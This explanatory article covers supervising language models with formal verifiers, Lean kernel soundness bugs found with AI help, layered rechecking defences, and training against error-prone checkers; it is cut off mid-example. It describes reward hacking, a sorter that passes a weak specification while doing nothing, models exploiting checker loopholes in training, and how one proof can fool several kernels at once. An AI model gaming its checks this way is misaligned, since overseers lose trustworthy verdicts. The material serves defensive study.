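# Supervising Learned Systems with Formal Tools, and the Lessons of Expert Systems

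## What does it mean to supervise a learned system with a formal tool?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's written instructions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the best-known kind. Nobody can inspect the billions of numbers inside such a model and tell what it will do in a given case, so developers supervise it by showing it examples, scoring its answers and checking its output. People can do this work, as can other learned models that imitate people's ratings and, for some tasks, formal tools. A formal tool is a program that judges or produces answers by explicit rules, such as those of chess, arithmetic or logical deduction.

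Formal tools are appealing because a proof checker, for example, can check proofs far too long for anyone to read and, time limits aside, always returns the same verdict on the same proof. But someone has to specify what counts as a correct answer in a language the tool accepts, and the tool's exactness can't correct a mistake in that specification.

### Verifiers, planners and engines

A verifier, or checker, accepts or rejects a candidate answer against a stated criterion. For example, the "check" button in a sudoku app checks whether each row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once, and it doesn't need a method for solving the puzzle. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step, is a verifier for much harder material.

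A planner finds a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal. A phone's route finder, for example, plans the turns and roads that lead to a destination. A planner relies on a domain model, a formal description of the objects, the actions and their effects. For the route finder, this is the map. If the map still shows a bridge that closed last week, the planner may return a route across it that is valid according to the map but impossible to drive.

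An engine computes answers or values by search, simulation or symbolic deduction. A chess engine, for example, gives the best move in a position and a score for each side's chances. The categories overlap because they describe the job a program is doing. A chess engine can also reject illegal moves, and the same logic solver can be an engine in one project and a verifier in another.

### Four ways to supervise a model

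A tool can produce training examples, filter a model's answers, supply the reward during training, or check outputs once the model is in use.

Geometry offers a clear case of a formal tool supplying training examples. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system. They generated nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises and ran an engine that deduced what followed from each by fixed rules. They then traced every conclusion back to the premises it needed. After removing duplicates, they had more than 100 million theorems with proofs, none written by a person. They trained a language model on these and paired it with the engine. Whenever the engine ran out of deductions, the model proposed an extra point to construct, and the engine tried again. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone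 solved 14 and the pair solved 25.

Filtering happens after the model has answered. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, which uses a language model to write several candidate programs and tests, preferring tests with inputs on which the candidates disagree. For example, if the developer asks for the elements that two lists share, some candidates might return [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], while others return [2]. The developer decides whether the test is correct, and TiCoder runs the candidates and drops those that fail. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. Filtering doesn't change the model unless its developers then train it on the surviving answers.

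With reward, the tool's verdict goes into the model. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: the model makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become likelier. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program's verdict on each answer is the score. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name, and *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the loop plainly. Take a question $Q$ with its verifier $V$; let the model generate answers $a_1, \dots, a_G$; compute $r_i = V(a_i)$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail; update the model towards the passes. The objective in *Tulu 3* is

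$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[\,v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)]\,\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before. The function $v$ is a fixed amount (10 in this case) for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second term, with weight $\beta$, is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

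The checkers in that project were simple. For about 15,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, and for about 15,000 other prompts it tested whether the reply met a stated constraint. The gains were modest, with the smaller model's score on a set of school word problems rising from 84.3% to 87.6%. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed that the method could produce much larger gains. Its developers rewarded a model called R1-Zero only for correct results and proper format, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They sampled 16 answers to each question and credited each answer according to how its reward compared with the group's average, so the model learned nothing from a question when all 16 answers received the same reward.

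In the fourth use, a formal tool checks the system's output after training. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service that compares a chatbot's replies with a company's written policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes how it works. The customer uploads a document of rules, software extracts logical rules and variables from it, and the customer reviews them. When the chatbot replies, language models translate the reply into the same logic, and a solver checks whether it contradicts the rules. The service reports the result, and the customer decides whether to block the reply. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, using Lean to check each proposed tool call, which is a command the agent would use to act on other software.

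In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promised both "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and "up to 99% accuracy". A proof is either valid or not, so the percentage presumably enters when a learned model translates the English. AWS acknowledges that the accuracy of the whole check depends on this translation.

Human ratings and learned reward models (neural networks trained to predict which answer a judge would prefer) can supervise tasks for which no rule exists, but they are less reliable than rules. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided reward models for mathematics and code because they had led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. It did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness, for which it had no rule, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer exposure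 risked reward hacking there too. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for symbolic checks on neural problem-solvers, distinguishes learned judges from such checks by what each guarantees, since a learned judge is right only with some probability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and lists only one failure mode for RLVR, answers that pass verification without being correct. That is still a large problem. *Tulu 3* reports over-optimisation even with its simple checkers. As training for the reward moved models further from their starting point, their average scores across all benchmarks tended to fall.

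### Specification, soundness and completeness

The specification is the formal statement of what counts as correct. A verifier is sound if everything it accepts meets the specification, and complete if it accepts everything that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a verifier that rejects every answer is sound and one that accepts every answer is complete.

Ordinary software tests lack soundness because they run a program on finitely many inputs, and a program can pass them all and still fail on another. Answer matching in mathematics tends to lack completeness. *Tulu 3* found that models often gave their answers in an unexpected format, and that letting the scoring program look for the answer in three ways instead of one sometimes raised reported scores by as much as 10 points.

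Soundness and completeness relate a verifier to its specification, whereas false positives and false negatives are measured against what people intended. A false positive is a wrong answer that the tool accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Even a perfectly sound verifier can keep producing false positives if its specification is too weak. Either kind of error can distort training, since the model learns from the verdicts.

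(Readers of the literature should watch the vocabulary. Lahiri applies the two words to specifications, where they trade places: a sound specification rejects no correct program, and a complete one rejects the incorrect ones.)

### Does S in E satisfy φ?

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) states the standard question of formal verification in the form that much later work uses. The verifier takes a model of the system, $S$, a model of the environment in which it runs, $E$, and the property that the system should have, $\varphi$. It returns YES or NO. A NO usually comes with a counterexample, a particular run of the system that violates the property, and some tools attach a proof to a YES. On a lecture slide, Seshia shortens the question to whether $S \parallel E$ satisfies $\varphi$, where the bars mean that the system and environment run together.

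For example, a self-driving car might have to keep a minimum distance from every other object. The car's control program is $S$, the distance rule is $\varphi$, and $E$ has to cover the road, the weather and the other drivers. A YES then means that the car keeps its distance if the real car matches $S$ and the real street stays within what $E$ allows.

People write the environment model $E$ and the specification $\varphi$, and Seshia and colleagues explain why both are hard to write. For a device driver, the boundary between system and environment is clear, and engineers can err on the safe side by letting $E$ allow more behaviour than the real environment does. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and an overly permissive $E$ produces many counterexamples that could never happen. $\varphi$ is hard because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian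 against which to verify the car's pedestrian recogniser. Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead, since a distance rule is easy to state at that level. That seems right for $\varphi$, but it doesn't make $E$ any easier to write.

Language models now draft specifications too, which speeds up the writing. The user is still responsible for the result because, as Lahiri argues, only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Errors in these drafts can be easy to miss. In one *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) task, paired numbers must have no common factor greater than 1. One model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6.

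Most formal supervision of language models takes $S$ to be a single output, such as a proof, a program or a reply to a customer, because verifying a neural network itself is very hard. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues were already worried about networks with thousands of parameters. A YES about one output doesn't guarantee anything about the model's next one.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

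A small example shows how all this can go wrong with every tool in perfect order. A programmer wants a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers. $S$ is the routine, $E$ allows any finite list $x$ as input, and the programmer writes down as $\varphi$ that the output must be in increasing order:

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ and all positions } i < j:\quad \mathrm{out}(x)_i \le \mathrm{out}(x)_j$$

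Suppose the specification for a sorting routine requires only that no pair of elements in the output be out of order. An ordinary routine that turns [5,3,1] into [1,3,5] meets it, and so does one that ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so a sound verifier will return YES and can supply a proof. Lecture notes from Northeastern University use a similar program that returns only the first element of the list.

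If the verdict is used as a reward, a model that writes real sorting routines will sometimes make a mistake and score 0, while one that writes a program that always returns the empty list will score 1 every time, with less code. The training signal differs between the two only in that the empty list earns the reward more reliably, so training will tend to favour it.

The repair is to also require that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same elements, each appearing as many times as before. Without the requirement on counts, a routine could turn [2,1,2] into [1,2]. The output must still be required to be sorted, because a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies the permutation condition. It is easy to make mistakes about these conditions. *Week 9*, a chapter on specifications from an online course in Lean, states both correctly but then says that the empty list would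 satisfy the permutation condition alone, which is true only if the input was also empty. Even the repaired specification does not limit running time. A routine that tries one ordering after another until it finds a sorted one satisfies it, and twenty different numbers have about 2.4 quintillion orderings.

Experts miss such gaps as well. Lahiri reports that expert reviewers gave the label "strong" to a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice, so it accepted an empty result even when the lists had elements in common. An automated check found the gap by replacing correct outputs with altered ones and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

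### From intent to behaviour

The sorting example broke at one place in a longer chain:

human intent → specification → tool → trained model → behaviour in use

Errors can enter at each arrow. The specification may leave out part of what people want, as the ordering rule did. The tool may apply the specification wrongly, through a bug or because it tests only some inputs. The model may learn whatever produces a passing verdict instead of the skill the verdict was supposed to indicate. In use, the model may receive requests unlike those in training, or be checked by a tool that does not cover what matters. In AWS's example of such a gap, a student's claim that a fake doctor's note allows late homework might be judged valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake.

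A mistranslation into formal language matters less when the formal tool's verdict is used for training than when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system that searches for proofs in Lean. It was trained on some 80 million formal statements that a language model had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. Many translations could be unfaithful without spoiling the training, since a mistranslated problem is still a problem to prove or disprove. For the benchmarks that measured the system's ability, though, people formalised the problems by hand. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended, as the Lean Language Reference explains in *Validating a Lean Proof*.

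### Expert systems

The builders of expert systems worked with the same chain some fifty years ago. An expert system is a program that reasons with rules taken from human specialists. It stores facts and if–then rules, and an inference program applies the rules, either forwards from the known facts to new conclusions or backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s for medical diagnosis, drew its rules from doctors, and businesses adopted the method widely in the 1980s. The specialist's judgement corresponded to human intent, the rules to the specification, and the inference program to the tool. The advice came directly from the rules, with no trained model in between, so the system was easier to inspect. But capturing the specialist's judgement in rules remained difficult. If a doctor forgot to mention an exception,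 the inference program could apply every rule correctly and still recommend the wrong treatment.

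## How far can a proof checker be trusted when AI searches for its bugs?

Lean is probably the strongest case for formal supervision, because whether it accepts a proof depends on a small program, the kernel, that checks every step by fixed rules. In the summer of 2026, though, people using AI to search for bugs found several ways to make the kernel accept false statements. How much this matters depends on the kind of bugs they found and on what Lean's developers have since built around the kernel.

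### How a proof becomes a term

Lean stores a proof as a term, a piece of data much like an expression in a programming language, and treats the statement it proves as the term's type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a function that takes a pair and swaps its halves:

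$$(h \mapsto \langle h_2, h_1 \rangle) \;:\; A \land B \to B \land A$$

The kernel checks this by working out types. Since $h$ is a proof of "A and B", its second half $h_2$ proves B and its first half $h_1$ proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A", as the statement requires. If the author had forgotten to swap the halves, the types wouldn't match and the kernel would reject the term. Long proofs need many more steps and some further rules, but the kernel checks them in the same way.

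Hardly anyone writes these terms by hand. Mathematicians and language models write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "argue by induction", and Lean's elaborator runs them to build the term. The tactics can have bugs, and the model can be guessing or trying to cheat. If the kernel is correct, none of this matters, because a term of the right type is a proof no matter who or what produced it.

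However, a bug in the kernel can make the whole checker unreliable. Logicians write False for a statement that has no proof, and any conclusion follows from it by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a bad term as a proof of False, the term's author can use it to "prove" any statement.

### What else has to be right

The trusted base is larger than the kernel. First, the logic that the kernel implements must be consistent, meaning it has no proof of False. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner as reassurance. Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinities. A mathematician who trusts set theory therefore has good reason to trust Lean's logic.

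Authors can also add axioms. Ordinary Lean mathematics relies on three: that statements which imply each other are equal, the axiom of choice, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as equal. A command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and any axiom beyond these three is a reason to look closer.

One false proof relied on Lean's compiler, the program that turns Lean code into machine code. Lean has a shortcut, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and adopts the result as an axiom. The security firm Trail of Bits, reviewing code with GPT-5.6, found a function for cutting up text whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. When the function was asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Together, these results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Trail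 of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses that contradiction to "prove" the theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and listing the proof's axioms would have revealed the extra one.

The kernel is a compiled program that needs a runtime to manage its memory and a library for arithmetic on large whole numbers, and both have had bugs. Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026 describe a counter in the runtime that could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The kernel could then keep using memory that the runtime had already released, and an attacker could have used the bug to prove False. The same notes require a newer version of the arithmetic library because older ones gave wrong results in rare cases.

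Trust also depends on where the checking happens. A Lean file can contain metaprograms, programs that run while Lean is reading the file, and these normally share a process, and so memory, with the kernel. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious metaprogram get a proof of False accepted, though the developers pointed out that such a metaprogram already had cruder ways to do the same thing. Rocq, an older proof assistant formerly named Coq, has this weakness too. A reply in its users' forum, under *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, explains that tactics are outside the trusted base only as long as they don't corrupt memory, and that a Rocq user can corrupt memory.

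### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained none of the placeholders that Lean allows for missing proofs. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

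Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready one hour later. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, explains what had gone wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a list of numbers is either empty or a number followed by another list of numbers. The type is nested when its definition uses it inside another type, as with a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To handle a nested type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. But some types have a phantom parameter, a label that their contents don't use, like "metres" on a box that contains only a number. The translation to the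 auxiliary type dropped these labels, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a nonsensical term there and derive False from it.

Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad term, but Kumar's file bypassed it with a metaprogram that sent the definition directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprograms, but de Moura rejected the idea. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory, so the kernel has to reject bad terms without relying on any other part of Lean to filter them.

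Nanoda did check the spot that the official kernel missed, but it had an unrelated bug. When a term extracted one component from a larger structure, nanoda didn't verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's current version had fixed it, but the version that accepted Kumar's file was a week old. The term hidden in the spot that the kernel didn't check was one that the old nanoda would accept. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that models had just become good enough to find both bugs.

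### The bugs that followed

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 sort the summer's fixes by whether a bad proof could survive being exported as plain data and rechecked elsewhere. Bad proofs that relied on two of the soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz file, could survive this, but those that relied on three others could not.

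Some mistakes were subtle. For example, to save time, the kernel stored pairs of terms it had found equal and grouped them, so if it had found $a$ equal to $b$ and $b$ equal to $c$, it also treated $a$ and $c$ as equal. This inference is valid for true equality, but the kernel's equality test is deliberately incomplete and sometimes fails to recognise equal terms. Comparing $a$ with $c$ directly could therefore give "no" where the grouping gave "yes", so the result depended on the order of earlier comparisons. An OpenAI agent used this flaw to build two different proofs of False, both of which Nanoda rejected.

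OpenAI's models generated another, more worrying exploit in August. The kernel had a faulty test for whether a term was a statement or some other kind of object, which made it possible to prove False. Nanoda accepted the bogus proof too. The developers believed that lean4lean, a third kernel, did not have the bug, which suggests that nanoda did. Unlike the Collatz file, this proof apparently didn't need a separate trick for each checker.

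People working with AI also found seven bugs in Rocq. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries across Lean's checkers and other proof assistants.

All of this shows what a model can do when asked to look for bugs, but not whether it would look for them unprompted to avoid the work of finding a real proof. In December 2026 Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request, only publicity stunts arranged to look that way. (This is separate from loopholes around the kernel, which models have exploited during training.) He is well placed to know, but a successful exploit looks like a valid proof until another checker rejects it. His observation is therefore stronger evidence about proofs that people have rechecked than about the many that only one kernel has checked.

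### When are two checkers better than one?

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts one bad proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. In general,

$$P(\text{both accept}) = P(\text{first accepts}) \times P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepts})$$

and the benefit of the second checker depends entirely on the last factor. If the two have the same bugs, it is 1, and the second checker adds nothing except running time.

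Checkers can share bugs for several reasons. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for handling inductive types was ported from the official kernel. Any kernel that runs on Lean's runtime could inherit the overflowing counter, but nanoda, which is written in Rust, was unaffected. Independent authors can also make the same mistake about a difficult rule, which is presumably what happened with the test for statements. All the checkers also share a specification, so if Lean's logic were inconsistent, every checker that implemented it faithfully would accept the same proof of False.

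These probabilities apply to bad proofs that arise by accident, not to ones that someone deliberately searches for. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sets of bad proofs that the two checkers accept. A search can succeed if $A_1 \cap A_2$ is nonempty, however rare its members are. The two Collatz bugs were unrelated, and a single file would almost never have triggered both by accident. But because the official kernel ignored a whole region of the definition, the term that fooled nanoda could be placed there. A bug that makes a checker skip part of its input is particularly bad in this respect, because the skipped part can contain whatever another checker gets wrong.

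Additional checkers still make an exploit harder to find, because each checker must have its own exploitable bug, a single proof must exploit all the bugs, and fixing any one of them breaks the exploit. After the Collatz affair, de Moura advised people to keep using an independent kernel and to keep both kernels up to date. The number of available checkers has grown since then, and Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a site that tests them against each other.

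### Isolation and verified kernels

In June 2026, a month before the Collatz file, Lean's developers launched comparator, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources. Lean's timeline describes it as a sandboxed judge that exports proofs and rechecks them independently. The user supplies a challenge, a short file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator checks that the submitted proof is for exactly that statement and adds no forbidden axioms, then passes the exported proof to a kernel. Because the export is only data, a metaprogram in the original file can't tamper with the kernel that reads it.

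This stops Hulin's bug and others like it, but not a mistake in the kernel's own rules, and according to Lean's notice of 28 July 2026, the Collatz bug worked even through comparator. The online version now runs nanoda by default as well. In October, Lean gained a single command for rechecking a project in a sandbox. Its "paranoid" mode uses four additional kernels and a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, which could otherwise lead to a wrong answer.

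A more thorough remedy is to prove that a checker never accepts a proof of False. Mario Carneiro has been working on such a proof for lean4lean for several years, but it did not yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks that finishing this part would have exposed the bug. Breitner looked for a quicker route, and at the end of July he had Claude start on a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It worked on a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

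His next checker, con-leche, avoids that overhead because a single proof covers every run of the program. de Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem is that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which interprets every type as a set and every term as a member of one. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The checker is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

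The theorem rules out programming mistakes of the kind that people found in the official kernel. It assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. The argument is also partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only if the proof depended on that bug, and other kernels can recheck it.

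That leaves the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. To guard against faults in them, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A bad proof that got past con-leche through a fault in Lean's runtime would probably fail in con-ron, because the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same fault. But con-ron adds little protection against a mistake in the algorithm or its consistency proof, which the two programs share. Nanoda is more useful there because its code was written separately.

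The Rust compiler also has bugs. In the work behind Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), researchers asked Claude to prove that ordinary Rust code can't misuse memory. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads memory after its release. This doesn't show that con-ron gives wrong verdicts. An invalid proof would get past the pair only if it triggered a bug in each toolchain and both bugs led to acceptance.

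### Is the kernel too large?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's troubles come from its design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects to storing proofs as terms and to the amount of machinery inside the kernel.

Paulson's alternative goes back to LCF, a proof assistant of the 1970s. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains that an LCF-style system has a protected data type for theorems, and other code can obtain a theorem only by calling a small set of trusted functions, one for each rule of inference. Any theorem must therefore have been derived by the rules, so the system doesn't need to keep the proof. Lean stores proofs as terms, which take up a great deal of memory, and the supposed advantage is that someone else can check them. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first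 car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed.

Paulson's complaint about size is about how much a system assumes rather than derives. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles. Isabelle's developers laboriously built inductive types and recursive functions from these principles outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work can't produce a proof of False. Lean has inductive types built into its kernel, and Rocq's kernel has had soundness bugs in its handling of recursive functions. For anyone who cares most about soundness, Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants in the LCF tradition, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

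De Moura argues for proof terms because they separate finding a proof from checking it. The kernel can run in its own process, on its own machine if necessary, and take only the term as input. An LCF-style system normally relies on the programming language to protect its theorems from other code in the same process. This is reasonable when colleagues wrote the other code, but less reasonable when it comes from a model that might have an incentive to break the protection, as the memory problem in Rocq illustrates.

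Paulson's view of the value of independent checkers was out of date within days. On 1 August de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the further bugs that Selsam had found by then, and later that month it rejected both exploits of the equality cache. The exploits were proofs built to fool the official kernel, not errors in ordinary mathematics, but deliberate attacks are what matter when an untrusted model writes the proofs. Paulson's point about size is better supported. Much of the summer's trouble came from inductive types, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic. Breitner has also written a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from a few basic ones and proves that they behave correctly, which is much the kind of work Paulson has in mind.

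### Rechecking the Riemann hypothesis

The new checkers soon had a serious test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read in a day. By the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct.

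They used four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published on a mathematics blog eight days earlier. The tests are whether the formal statement is the intended one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. The first is often much harder than it was in this case, where the statement was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was Mathlib's statement.

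Sutherland (2026) describes one set of checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, and the theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had altered its definitions. The checker nanoda accepted the exported proof after 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche accepted it after just over three minutes on 64. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five needed a higher step limit. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof, so it helps that others reproduced the export and ran checkers of their own.

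The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict, because the proof used a kind of inductive type that they didn't support. A newer con-leche did support it, and by the next day the communities could list con-ron among the checkers that had examined the proof. Requiring every checker to agree makes false positives rarer, but a missing feature in any one checker can then delay the acceptance of a correct proof.

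It is very hard to see how a false proof could have passed the official kernel after the summer's repairs, several kernels with separately written code, and one whose algorithm comes with a proof of consistency. The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, though, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory for repeating the full comparison. These sizes give some support to Paulson's complaint about stored proofs. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the present way of running external kernels won't scale that far. Lean will need a more compact export format, and checkers that can recheck a project piece by piece as it changes.

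## What happens when a model is trained against a checker that makes mistakes?

Few checkers that developers use as rewards are as reliable as Lean's kernel. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a checker with fixed rules for comparing answers produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

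When a checker's verdict is the reward, some of its mistakes become more frequent during training. The harm depends more on whether the model can learn to trigger a mistake than on how common that mistake is at the start.

### How a wrong verdict changes the model

DeepSeek-R1's training method, which compares each answer's reward with its group's average, is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the $G$ answers in a group have rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, each 1 or 0, the advantage of answer $i$ is

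$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the checker passed one of those four by mistake, that wrong answer also gets +1.73. The formula uses only the checker's results, so GRPO reinforces whatever the checker accepts.

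### Random errors

Let $t$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$, the false-positive rate, and rejects right answers at a rate $\rho^-$, the false-negative rate. Suppose for now that nothing else about an answer affects the chance of an error. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. Since $t$ is either 0 or 1, one formula covers both cases:

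$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid t] = (1-t)\,\rho^+ + t\,(1-\rho^-) = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,t$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. The remaining term is the true reward multiplied by $J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, which statisticians call Youden's index. If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, $J$ is 0.7. Right answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so over many samples the updates still favour right answers, but by less than they would with a perfect checker. At $J=0$ the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 they favour wrong answers.

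Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how training proceeds. If $p$ is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every factor except $J$ is positive while $p$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers die out or take over. Otherwise, noise only changes how long this takes. In an experiment that trained a small model to write Python while randomly flipping the checker's verdicts, accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted.

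Real training runs stop long before the limit that the equation describes. Gupta and Joshi report that the Python model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts, but at $J=0.3$ it scored 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when false positives did. With a drift penalty like the one in *Tulu 3*, even unlimited training may not close the gap. Models differ greatly in how much noise they tolerate. In one of the surveyed studies, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. A Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped, where $J$ was still 0.4.

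Random rewards have a $J$ of 0, so a model should learn nothing from them, yet they raised the score of one Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on newer problems, and other model families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Another is that a quirk of the update rule strengthened useful behaviors the model already had. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a rising test score is poor evidence that the checker works well.

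### Errors the model can learn to trigger

Many of a checker's mistakes are systematic. For example, it may accept any answer that contains a certain keyword or is malformed in a particular way, and its false-positive rate then depends on how often the model produces such answers.

Suppose that the model's honest attempts pass 30% of the time, while a trick always passes and is always wrong. The trick makes up 1% of answers at first. A simple rule from the mathematics of natural selection says that the log-odds of a strategy rise at each step in proportion to its advantage over the alternative. If $s$ is the trick's share of answers and $\eta=0.5$, then

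$$\Delta \log\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta\,(1-0.3) = 0.35$$

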